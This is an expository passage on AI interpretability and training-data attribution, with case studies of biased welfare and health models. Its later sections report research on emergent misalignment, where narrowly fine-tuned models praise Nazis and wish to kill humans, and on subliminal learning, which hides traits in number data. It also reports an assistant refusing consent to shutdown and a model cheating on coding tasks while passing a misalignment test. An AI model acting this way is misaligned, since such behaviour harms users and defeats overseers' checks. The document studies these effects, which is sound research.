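A few years earlier, the choice of target had been the central issue in a better-known case in American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to find patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied models of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

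The model did not use race, and its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. To explain the difference in cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work commitments, the way doctors treat Black patients, and those patients' trust in doctors.

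The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target:

| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk group |
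|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The doctors who made the final decisions corrected only a little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with a mixture of predicted cost and predicted health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers began working together to use a better target in a later version.

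A readable version of this model would have accurately shown how each diagnosis or past bill affected predicted cost. A reader who knew the target was cost might have guessed the problem, just as someone who knows hospitals might question the low pneumonia risk of asthma patients. The researchers needed the patients' health records to confirm it, because those records showed how ill people with the same score were.

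The target was easier to replace in the American case, because the researchers had a better measure of need in the same hospital's records. In Amsterdam, the target was a judgement by the city's staff, and a better one would probably have required investigating a random sample of applicants, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

### What the readable model was good for

Amsterdam found Smart Check's faults, argued about them in public and stopped before many people suffered. Most of the credit belongs to the city's openness rather than the model's readability, though the faults might have lasted for years in a secret system that nobody could read. The Participation Council needed only a list of inputs to object to the use of age, and the bias tests needed only the model's decisions, the outcomes and some facts about the applicants. Lighthouse Reports had already found bias against women,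 parents and non-native Dutch speakers in Rotterdam's welfare model, which used a method much harder to read. Its *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the journalists sought the training data, model file and code for that system together.

The readable design helped more with individual cases. Because the journalists had the model, they could build a hypothetical applicant and see how Smart Check would score them. An official could have used the model's curves to explain why an application was flagged, and the applicant could have disputed the fact behind the flag. The curves would also have revealed a crude fault, such as a sharp rise in risk for people with no savings. These are advantages over a model that nobody can follow, although the laboratory evidence suggests that seeing how the model worked might not have made officials any better at correcting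 its mistakes.

Stopping Smart Check did not remove bias from the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias its own tests had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The question is fair, and the city measured the caseworkers' bias only because it tried to build the model. But pointing to that bias does not answer the Participation Council, which had called the existing system discriminatory too, and objected to processing every applicant's data to find a small number of irregularities.

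The city has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains pre-pilot claims that the model picks cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

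Amsterdam still uses algorithms for people with low incomes. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes one, in use since July 2025, that identifies which requests for municipal tax relief qualify and leaves the final decision to a member of staff. Amnesty International wants governments to go further than Amsterdam did. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling by public bodies, and for them to stop using such systems before any ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026).

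## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

Amsterdam's staff could plot every curve in Smart Check, but they couldn't tell from the plots which of the 3,400 past investigations had shaped a given curve. Training-data attribution addresses questions like that by scoring every training example.

### Removing an example and training again

The ideal method is the one the lender used on its three loans, which is to leave an example out, train again and see what changes. For an example k and an output f, such as one applicant's score,

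effect of k on f = f(model trained on all examples) − f(model trained without k).

Retraining the model without each example takes three extra runs when there are three loans, but it is impractical for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore used the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates the effect of removing an example from the training data, using only the finished model.

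To derive it, give every example an importance of 1 in the total error, and then change the importance of example k by a small amount ε. Training now looks for the lowest point of

J(θ) + ε · L_k(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, J is the total error over all examples and L_k is the error on example k. At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so the slope of J was zero before the change. If θ then moves by a small amount Δ, the slope of J becomes roughly H · Δ, where H is the curvature of J, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The extra term adds a slope of ε · g_k, where g_k is the slope of L_k. At the new lowest point the two must cancel:

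H · Δ + ε · g_k = 0, so Δ = −ε · H⁻¹ · g_k.

Removing the example lowers its importance from 1 to 0, which means ε = −1. This gives

change in θ ≈ H⁻¹ · g_k

change in f ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · g_k,

where ∇f is how strongly the output depends on each weight. In a model with many weights, g_k is a list with one slope per weight (a gradient) and H is a square table. For a million weights the table has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

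### The estimate for the third loan

The lender can do this calculation by hand. The error on a loan is (y − wx)², and its slope with respect to w is −2x(y − wx). For the third loan, (3, 0), with w = 5/14, the slope is

g = −2 · 3 · (0 − 3 · 5/14) ≈ 6.43.

The curvature of the total error is H = 2 · (1 + 4 + 9) = 28. Removing the loan should therefore raise w by 6.43/28 ≈ 0.23, from 0.36 to 0.59. Exact removal raises it to 1.0. The influence function gives the right direction but little more than a third of the true change.

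The reason is that removal is a big step, and the influence function treats it as a tiny one. Let v be the importance of the third loan. Least squares then gives

w = 5 / (5 + 9v),

which is 0.36 at v = 1 and 1.0 at v = 0. The curve gets steeper as v falls, because the third loan is holding w down and the other two offer less and less resistance. The influence function follows the straight line that touches the curve at v = 1. In the formula, the mistake is in H, which still includes the third loan. Without that loan the curvature is 2 · (1 + 4) = 10, and 6.43/10 is 0.64, exactly the true change.

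*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds this correction into the method. For simple models, it amounts to dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's share of the curvature, here 9/14. In comparisons with actual retraining on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, the ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the corrected version came close. The correction hardly matters when examples greatly outnumber weights, because each example's share is then tiny. It matters most when a model has about as many weights as examples, or more, as neural networks often do.

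The error can change the answer an applicant gets. Someone with savings of 2 would score 1.17 with the estimated w and 2.0 with the exact one, both above the threshold of 0.8. Someone with savings of 1 would score 0.59 with the estimate, which is below the threshold, but 1.0 with the exact w. A lender relying on the estimate would wrongly tell this second applicant that the third loan made no difference to the refusal.

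### Four children in a hospital's records

Koh and Liang compared the influence function's predictions with the results of retraining on a handwritten-digit task. The predictions matched closely for a simple model. For a neural network with 2,616 weights that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network was tiny, and its retraining continued from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch. Later researchers found larger errors in modern networks.

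In another experiment, which bears on what people can learn from a readable model, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving four, of whom three had returned. The resulting model made mistakes about many children in the test data.

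Koh and Liang studied a model that was simple enough to read directly, a weighted sum of 127 facts about a patient. The weight on being a child didn't stand out, since 14 other facts had larger weights. But when they computed the influence of every training example on the model's wrong prediction for one child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Someone reading only the weights would probably have missed the effect of these four examples.

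### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

Other methods avoid the curvature or estimate it differently. Barez and colleagues describe TracIn, a 2020 method that adds up an example's effects along the training run. Each time gradient descent uses example k, it shifts the weights by −η · g_k, where η is the size of the step. That shift lowers the error on a test case z if the gradients for k and z point the same way. TracIn therefore sums over saved copies of the model, θ₁, θ₂ and so on:

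TracIn(k, z) = Σ_t η_t · ∇L_z(θ_t) · ∇L_k(θ_t).

It needs no curvature, but somebody must have saved the copies, and it misses whatever happened between them.

Datamodels take the opposite approach and use a great deal of retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets S of the data, record the output f(S) each time, and look for one score β per example such that the scores of the examples in S add up to roughly f(S). They choose the scores that minimise

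average over S of (Σ_{i in S} β_i − f(S))² + λ · Σ_i |β_i|,

where the last term pushes most scores towards zero. The lender has only seven possible training sets, so it can use them all. For the applicant with savings of 2, and leaving out the last term, the three loans get scores of 0.99, 1.19 and −0.71. The third loan again comes out as the one that hurts the applicant. But −0.71 is its typical effect across many possible files, whereas in the lender's actual file it lowers the score by 1.29.

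With realistic data a datamodel may need tens of thousands of training runs or more. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed a cheaper method. They approximate the trained network by a simple model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, and shrink those gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar they are to one another. They can then use an old formula for simple models:

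TRAK(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q.

Here φ(z) is the shrunken gradient for the output, and Φ holds the shrunken gradients for all training examples. Q holds, for each example, one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so examples the model handles well have little weight. The method replaces H with the matrix ΦᵀΦ. Park and colleagues average the result over several models and set the smallest scores to zero.

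The TRAK paper also proposed a test for any attribution method, which involves training models on 100 random halves of the data and measuring how well the method's scores predict the ranking of the models' outputs. On an image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. The models were small by today's standards, and the largest language model had 300 million weights.

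### Influence in a model with 52 billion weights

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They approximated H in separate blocks and, for each answer, searched at least 10 million passages of training text, only a fraction of the whole.

Grosse and colleagues traced one answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. In the smallest model, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that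 such role-playing probably comes from imitating similar scenes in the training text and not from sophisticated planning. This is useful evidence about a worrying answer, and an inventory of the model's features would not have supplied it.

Their results also suggest that an answer usually can't be traced to a single document. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. That influence is concentrated, but 1% of 10 million passages is still 100,000. An influence of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data multiplied the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and none of the passages they plotted reached this level.

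Oddly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to almost nothing.

These findings are less certain than the loan estimate because nobody could retrain the models to check them. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their scores with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the weights would change if training gave one example slightly more importance while keeping the weights and the model's other predictions close to what they were. Influence functions match this function well, but it may differ from the effect of retraining without the passage. The researchers also analysed models before fine-tuning, whereas the assistant that refused to be shut down was a larger, fine-tuned model. Their results help explain how a model learned to produce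 such an answer, but are weaker evidence of why the assistant gave it.

### Looking up the words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, do this for OLMo, a family of language models whose developers have published all the training data. For the largest model that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

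1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to match by accident, which are mostly long ones with unusual words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

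Searching 4.6 trillion tokens from start to finish would take far too long, so the system uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A search starts in the middle of the index and rules out half of the remaining entries at each step, so it needs only about 42 steps. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average.

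A user who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can see which web pages contained the sentence and judge whether to trust them. But Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat these pages as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Even if the sentence appears in ten pages, the model might have produced it without any of them.

Matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often lost the source of longer code snippets after someone renamed the variables, because each new name breaks the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Tracing a refusal this way would mostly identify the source of its phrasing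 rather than the source of the decision to refuse.

Searching training data by meaning instead of exact words can find related passages that are worded differently, but it doesn't show which passages caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes using this method for a language model designed to be interpretable. Computing influence was intractable at the developers' scale, even though they had all of the data and weights. They describe the method as a substitute for influence and say that it isn't a causal account.

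### Attributing a concept

Influence functions have a related weakness: they often pick out training examples that resemble the answer on the surface. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon. The reply happened to mention identity checks and speech laws, and ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

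Kowal and colleagues changed the question. They first found a pattern of activations that stands for a trait, such as being "evil", and then asked which training examples had strengthened this pattern. In the formula, the activation of the concept simply replaces the output:

influence on concept v ≈ ∇(activation of v) · H⁻¹ · g_k.

The method traced the weapon advice to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. It combines attribution with mechanistic interpretability, which supplies the concept.

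Researchers tested influence rankings by retraining two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken sums or objectionable opinions. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones, trained again, and had another AI system score how evil the new model's answers were. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the models clearly less evil, and ranking by concept worked better than ranking by answer in every set. Training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20% often produced a more evil model than training on the full set.

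The calculation is slow, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare H. A shortcut that measures only how strongly each example activates the concept as the model processes it took 57 seconds. The shortcut did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed entirely on the mistaken sums.

The shortcut did best on a real set of conversations. Fine-tuning a model on the whole set raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The gain in safety is small in absolute terms, but a developer would presumably welcome the same ability from a twentieth of the data.

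The researchers retrained the models and measured the result, so this is strong evidence that attribution can guide the choice of data. The evidence about any single example is weaker because they removed examples in bulk.

### Several questions in one

Which training data caused an output depends on what one holds fixed. This isn't apparent from the lender's least-squares formula, because it gives the same w whatever the order of the loans. Neural networks learn from their examples gradually, and Biderman and colleagues point out that data seen late in training have more influence.

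Suppose the lender trains in this way too. It starts with w = 0, goes through the three loans once, and after each loan changes w to

w + 0.1 · x · (y − wx).

The result for the applicant with savings of 2 depends on the order:

| Order of the loans | Final w | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) first, the others in either order | 0.46 | 0.92 | approve |
| (1, 1), then (3, 0), then (2, 2) | 0.41 | 0.81 | approve |
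| (2, 2), then (3, 0), then (1, 1) | 0.14 | 0.27 | refuse |
| (3, 0) last, the others in either order | 0.05 | 0.09 | refuse |

Without the third loan, the score is 0.92 whichever order the other two come in. The third loan caused the refusal if it came last, but had no effect if it came first, because w was still zero and the model already predicted that loan correctly. Averaged over the six possible orders, the score is 0.52 with the loan and 0.92 without it.

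A refused applicant wants to know how the loan affected the particular training run that produced the model, while a lender deciding whether to keep the loan in next year's file needs its average effect across runs, because the order of the examples will be different. Biderman and colleagues criticize researchers for often confusing these two questions. TRAK and datamodels estimate the average effect. *MAGIC* (2025) estimates the effect in a particular run by fixing every random choice and computing how the output would respond to changes in each example's weight throughout training. Its predictions are nearly perfect, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), and a single calculation covers the removal of any group of examples. However, it has to work back through the entire run, and it requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes.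 Like the influence function, it makes a linear approximation, so it would give the same 0.59 on the lender's original least-squares model.

Random variation makes either answer harder to check. Two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models if they start from different random weights, and Park and colleagues note that the data can't explain that difference. Removing one example often has a smaller effect than changing the starting weights. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of just 50 passages of text by training a small language model 2,550 times, once on all the data and once without each passage, for each of 50 random starting points. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) likewise found that the effects of single examples became visible only after averaging over very many runs. For this reason, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better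 Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends defining the effect of an example as an average over the randomness of training. This average can be measured, but it is less specific to the model that made the decision.

Even with no randomness, removing one example at a time can give misleading results. Suppose the lender's clerk had entered the third loan twice. In the least-squares model, the applicant would then score 0.43. Removing either copy raises the score to 0.71, still a refusal, and removing both raises it to 2.0. Tested separately, neither copy accounts for the refusal, although together they do. One example can also affect how a model memorises others. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which adding one person's details to the training data made a model about 7.5 times more prone to memorise other people's.

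When a model learns from the results of its own decisions, those decisions affect its later training data. A lender that retrains every year on the loans it granted never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The third loan would then have affected who got a loan the following year, and so which records exist. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that attribution must include this effect. Deleting the old record and retraining on today's file would leave most of this effect in place.

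### Secret data and missing records

All of these methods need the training examples, and most need the weights as well. Liu and colleagues could build OLMoTrace because OLMo's data are public. They say any company could run it on its own models, but training sets are often proprietary. A journalist or an expert witness who can only send questions to a model can't use any of these methods. With published weights, an outsider could measure how a suspicious document would affect the model, but that wouldn't show whether the document had been in the training data.

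Attribution can't settle every question, even for a company that has everything the method requires. Koh and Liang simulated a spam filter trained on emails, 10% of which were mislabeled. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data much faster than checking at random. But a person still had to read each email and decide whether it was spam, because an unusual email with the right label can be just as influential as a mislabeled one. Influence scores also wouldn't show whether the clerk had mistyped the lender's third loan, or whether the lender was allowed to use the record.

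Some faults aren't in any particular training example. The American hospital model predicted cost instead of illness, so its mistake was the choice of what to predict. Every record could have been correct, and ranking patients by influence would have shown only who most affected the predictions.

The four children are a similar case. Their records had enormous influence on the model, and someone looking for the cause of its errors might have deleted them, but the records were accurate. The model was wrong about children because Koh and Liang had removed the other twenty from the training set, and a method that scores training examples cannot score missing ones.

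## A narrow fine-tuning that changed a model's whole behaviour

Koh and Liang made their model fail by removing records, so an inspector would never have seen the data responsible. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, an AI safety nonprofit, caused a failure by adding training data. They had chosen all of the added data themselves, and anyone could have read it in a few days, but the result still surprised them.

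Researchers fine-tuned several large language models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for programming help, such as writing a function that copies a file, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as flawed. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis, recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom, and told a researcher that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it.

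The researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the aims and values its developers meant it to have, and this misalignment was emergent because nobody had trained the model for it. The researchers came across it while testing whether models can describe themselves. The model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so they began asking it harmless questions.

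On a selection of such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time, and on a larger set 5.9%. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in the older, smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code. Models that the team fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, so a loss of refusals alone does not explain the effect.

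*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have the effect. The second control is more informative because it shows that flawed code alone is not enough and that the apparent reason for writing it also matters.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison in four families of models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100:

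| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code left the two OpenAI models as well aligned as before. In Qwen3 it accounts for about a third of the drop in alignment, so some of the damage there came from fine-tuning itself.

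### What a reader of the data could not have known

Someone who read all 6,000 examples in advance could have predicted that the model would write worse code, but predicting the other changes in its behaviour would have required knowledge that the examples don't contain.

Whether narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned depends partly on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. The length of training also matters. Models in that study mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Even response length can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first appeared to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of how long the responses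 were.

The quality of the training answers does not reliably predict whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did so to a lesser degree.

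What a set of data will do to a model therefore depends on the model and the training procedure. The same was true of the lender, whose decision changed with the order of the three loans. But the lender could work out every case on paper, whereas here the only sure way to find out is to train the model and test it.

Measured rates of misalignment depend on how models are tested. The gap between 20% and 5.9% came from the choice of questions, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates also shift with the AI judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They built a benchmark with 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and excluded questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. Across eight open models and thirteen datasets, they found that the effect was real,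 since models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero. But two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways, so even a correct forecast of the rate would leave out much of what a developer wants to know.

### A feature for villains

Interpretability helped once the effect was known. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that the effect was not specific to insecure code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice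 suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, and they would be harder for a person checking the data to spot.

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To find out which of these mattered, they changed the model's activations h while it was answering:

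h → h + s · d,

where d is the feature's pattern and s is a strength that the researchers choose. If a feature drives the behaviour, a positive s should make the original model misaligned, and a negative s should make the fine-tuned model behave. Ten features stood out on both tests.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write in the voices of many kinds of characters during its original training on web text. Strengthening the villain's voice makes thousands of the bad answers that the fine-tuning rewards more likely at once, but it also changes the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as humanity, money and marriage.

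Fine-tuning also made some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, describes a feature that is most active where the assistant's reply begins, and that lost more activity than any other during fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. Weakening features of this kind in the original model did little harm, so they seem to protect against misalignment, while the villainous features actively produce it.

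The features also gave an earlier warning than the tests did. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The model began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the tests still showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a developer who relied on that test would have passed it, though other tests found it more deceptive.

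Looking inside the model helped with a forward question here. Wang and colleagues acknowledge how favourable the conditions were. They already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, it was easy to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short enough for the two versions of the model to be closely comparable. They also needed the fine-tuned model, so the feature can warn a developer during or after training but not before it.

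### Where the villain came from

Finding a feature that drives the behaviour doesn't explain why the model had that feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for an explanation in the original training data. In four open models, they found features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm that behaved like OpenAI's, and raising single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then applied training-data attribution to a million web documents from an open collection, and the top-ranked documents described villains, domination and harmful acts. This traced the behaviour further back than Wang and colleagues had, and it required both an account of the mechanism and access to the training text.

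There are competing explanations. Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. They had models play 100 different people and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. The share of extreme ratings in GPT-4o's answers rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Domingues and colleagues list other accounts that attribute the effect to the intentions the data imply or to properties of the training process. Each account rests on different models, data and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

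The evidence from inside the models is uneven too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. Three of the five attention components that ranked highest for misalignment were in the same places in every model, which suggests a common mechanism. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature. Steering experiments are good evidence that a villain feature can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is the whole cause in every model.

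### Predicting the effect from activations before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in the model as it was before the fine-tuning. A misaligned model does not misbehave equally on every question, and they wanted to predict which questions would go wrong. They ran 1,734 questions through the original models, recorded the activations for each question, and measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions. The prediction for question i is

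score_i ≈ w₀ + Σ_j w_j · (a_i · d_j)²,

where a_i is the question's activations, d_j is one of the directions and the weights w come from fitting the formula to scores the fine-tuned model had received. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores.

The result shows that the original model partly determined the outcome before fine-tuning on insecure or reckless examples began. The formula has to learn its weights from a model that has already been fine-tuned and scored, so it can help a developer predict results on further questions but not the effects of a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues also note that the original model can't determine everything, because then every narrow dataset would spoil the same answers by the same amount, which is not what they found.

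Two other results come closer to forecasting a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, because both use quantities that one can measure before any harmful training. Costa and Vicente cite work by Li and colleagues in which harmful answers after fine-tuning depended on how far a question was, before fine-tuning, from the average of the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had previously learned well than from tasks that were hard for it. The second result comes from an artificial setting with five subject areas, and we don't yet know how well it applies to the messier data that companies use.

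### A preference that passed through numbers

Betley and colleagues also made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on numbers such as 666 and 1488, a neo-Nazi code. Someone checking the training data carefully might have noticed those numbers, but would find nothing suspicious in the data used for subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported later in 2025.

Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. AI classifiers could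 not reliably detect the trait in the data.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or a closely matched one. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company.

Some algebra explains why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small amount of training moves the teacher's weights by Δ. Give both of them any input at all, and let g be the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g · Δ. Training the student to copy it moves the student's weights by

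η · (g · Δ) · g,

where η is again the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ, which gives η · (g · Δ)². A square is never negative. Whatever the input was about, copying the teacher's output never moves the student away from the direction the teacher took, and usually moves it some way along. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single small step.

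A model with two weights, p and q, illustrates the condition. Its answer to a number question is p + q, and its fondness for owls is p. Teacher and student both start at p = 1 and q = 1, so both answer 2. Training the teacher to like owls raises its p to 2, which also changes its answer to 3. The student is then trained to answer 3. Both weights affect the answer equally, so gradient descent raises each to 1.5, which increases the student's fondness for owls from 1 to 1.5.

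A student with a different origin, p = 1 and q = 3, is just as fond of owls as the first student was, but it answers 4. Learning to answer 3 lowers each weight by 0.5, so its fondness for owls falls to 0.5. The training example was "3" in both cases, so a person could not tell from the example whether a student's fondness for owls would rise or fall. They would need to know which model wrote the example, and that information would have to come from the developer's records.

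Subliminal learning also casts some doubt on the earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice that GPT-4o had written, so hidden traces of the misbehaving model in the text might have caused the misalignment. Their own results are evidence against this as a full explanation, because misalignment also appeared when they trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a grader only scored the model's own answers and rewarded the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues used the human-written chemistry answers to avoid such traces.

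### Why a model did something and why it came to do it

Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input and asking why it developed the behaviour in the first place, a distinction that fits these cases. They grant that answering the first question is useful, for instance to companies that must satisfy regulators, but think a science of AI has to answer the second. In their view, most research treats a model as a finished object when it is a snapshot of a process.

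The phrase "fix it in post" comes from film-making, where it means leaving mistakes for the editors to correct. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly images of white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress. The first is to predict a property of a model from its training set-up. Developers can already predict the overall error, which follows regular curves as models and computing power grow. The second is to notice during training that a model is going wrong and intervene. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces the desired properties. To show how far off this is, they give the example of an image generator that should draw women in a given profession as often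 as they really work in it. Setting the share of women in the training pictures to the real figure does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

They add that predicting results is not the same as understanding them, since one can fit a curve to past results without knowing what causes them. Zhang and colleagues' formula, for example, uses 150 random directions, so it can identify the questions that will go wrong without showing why.

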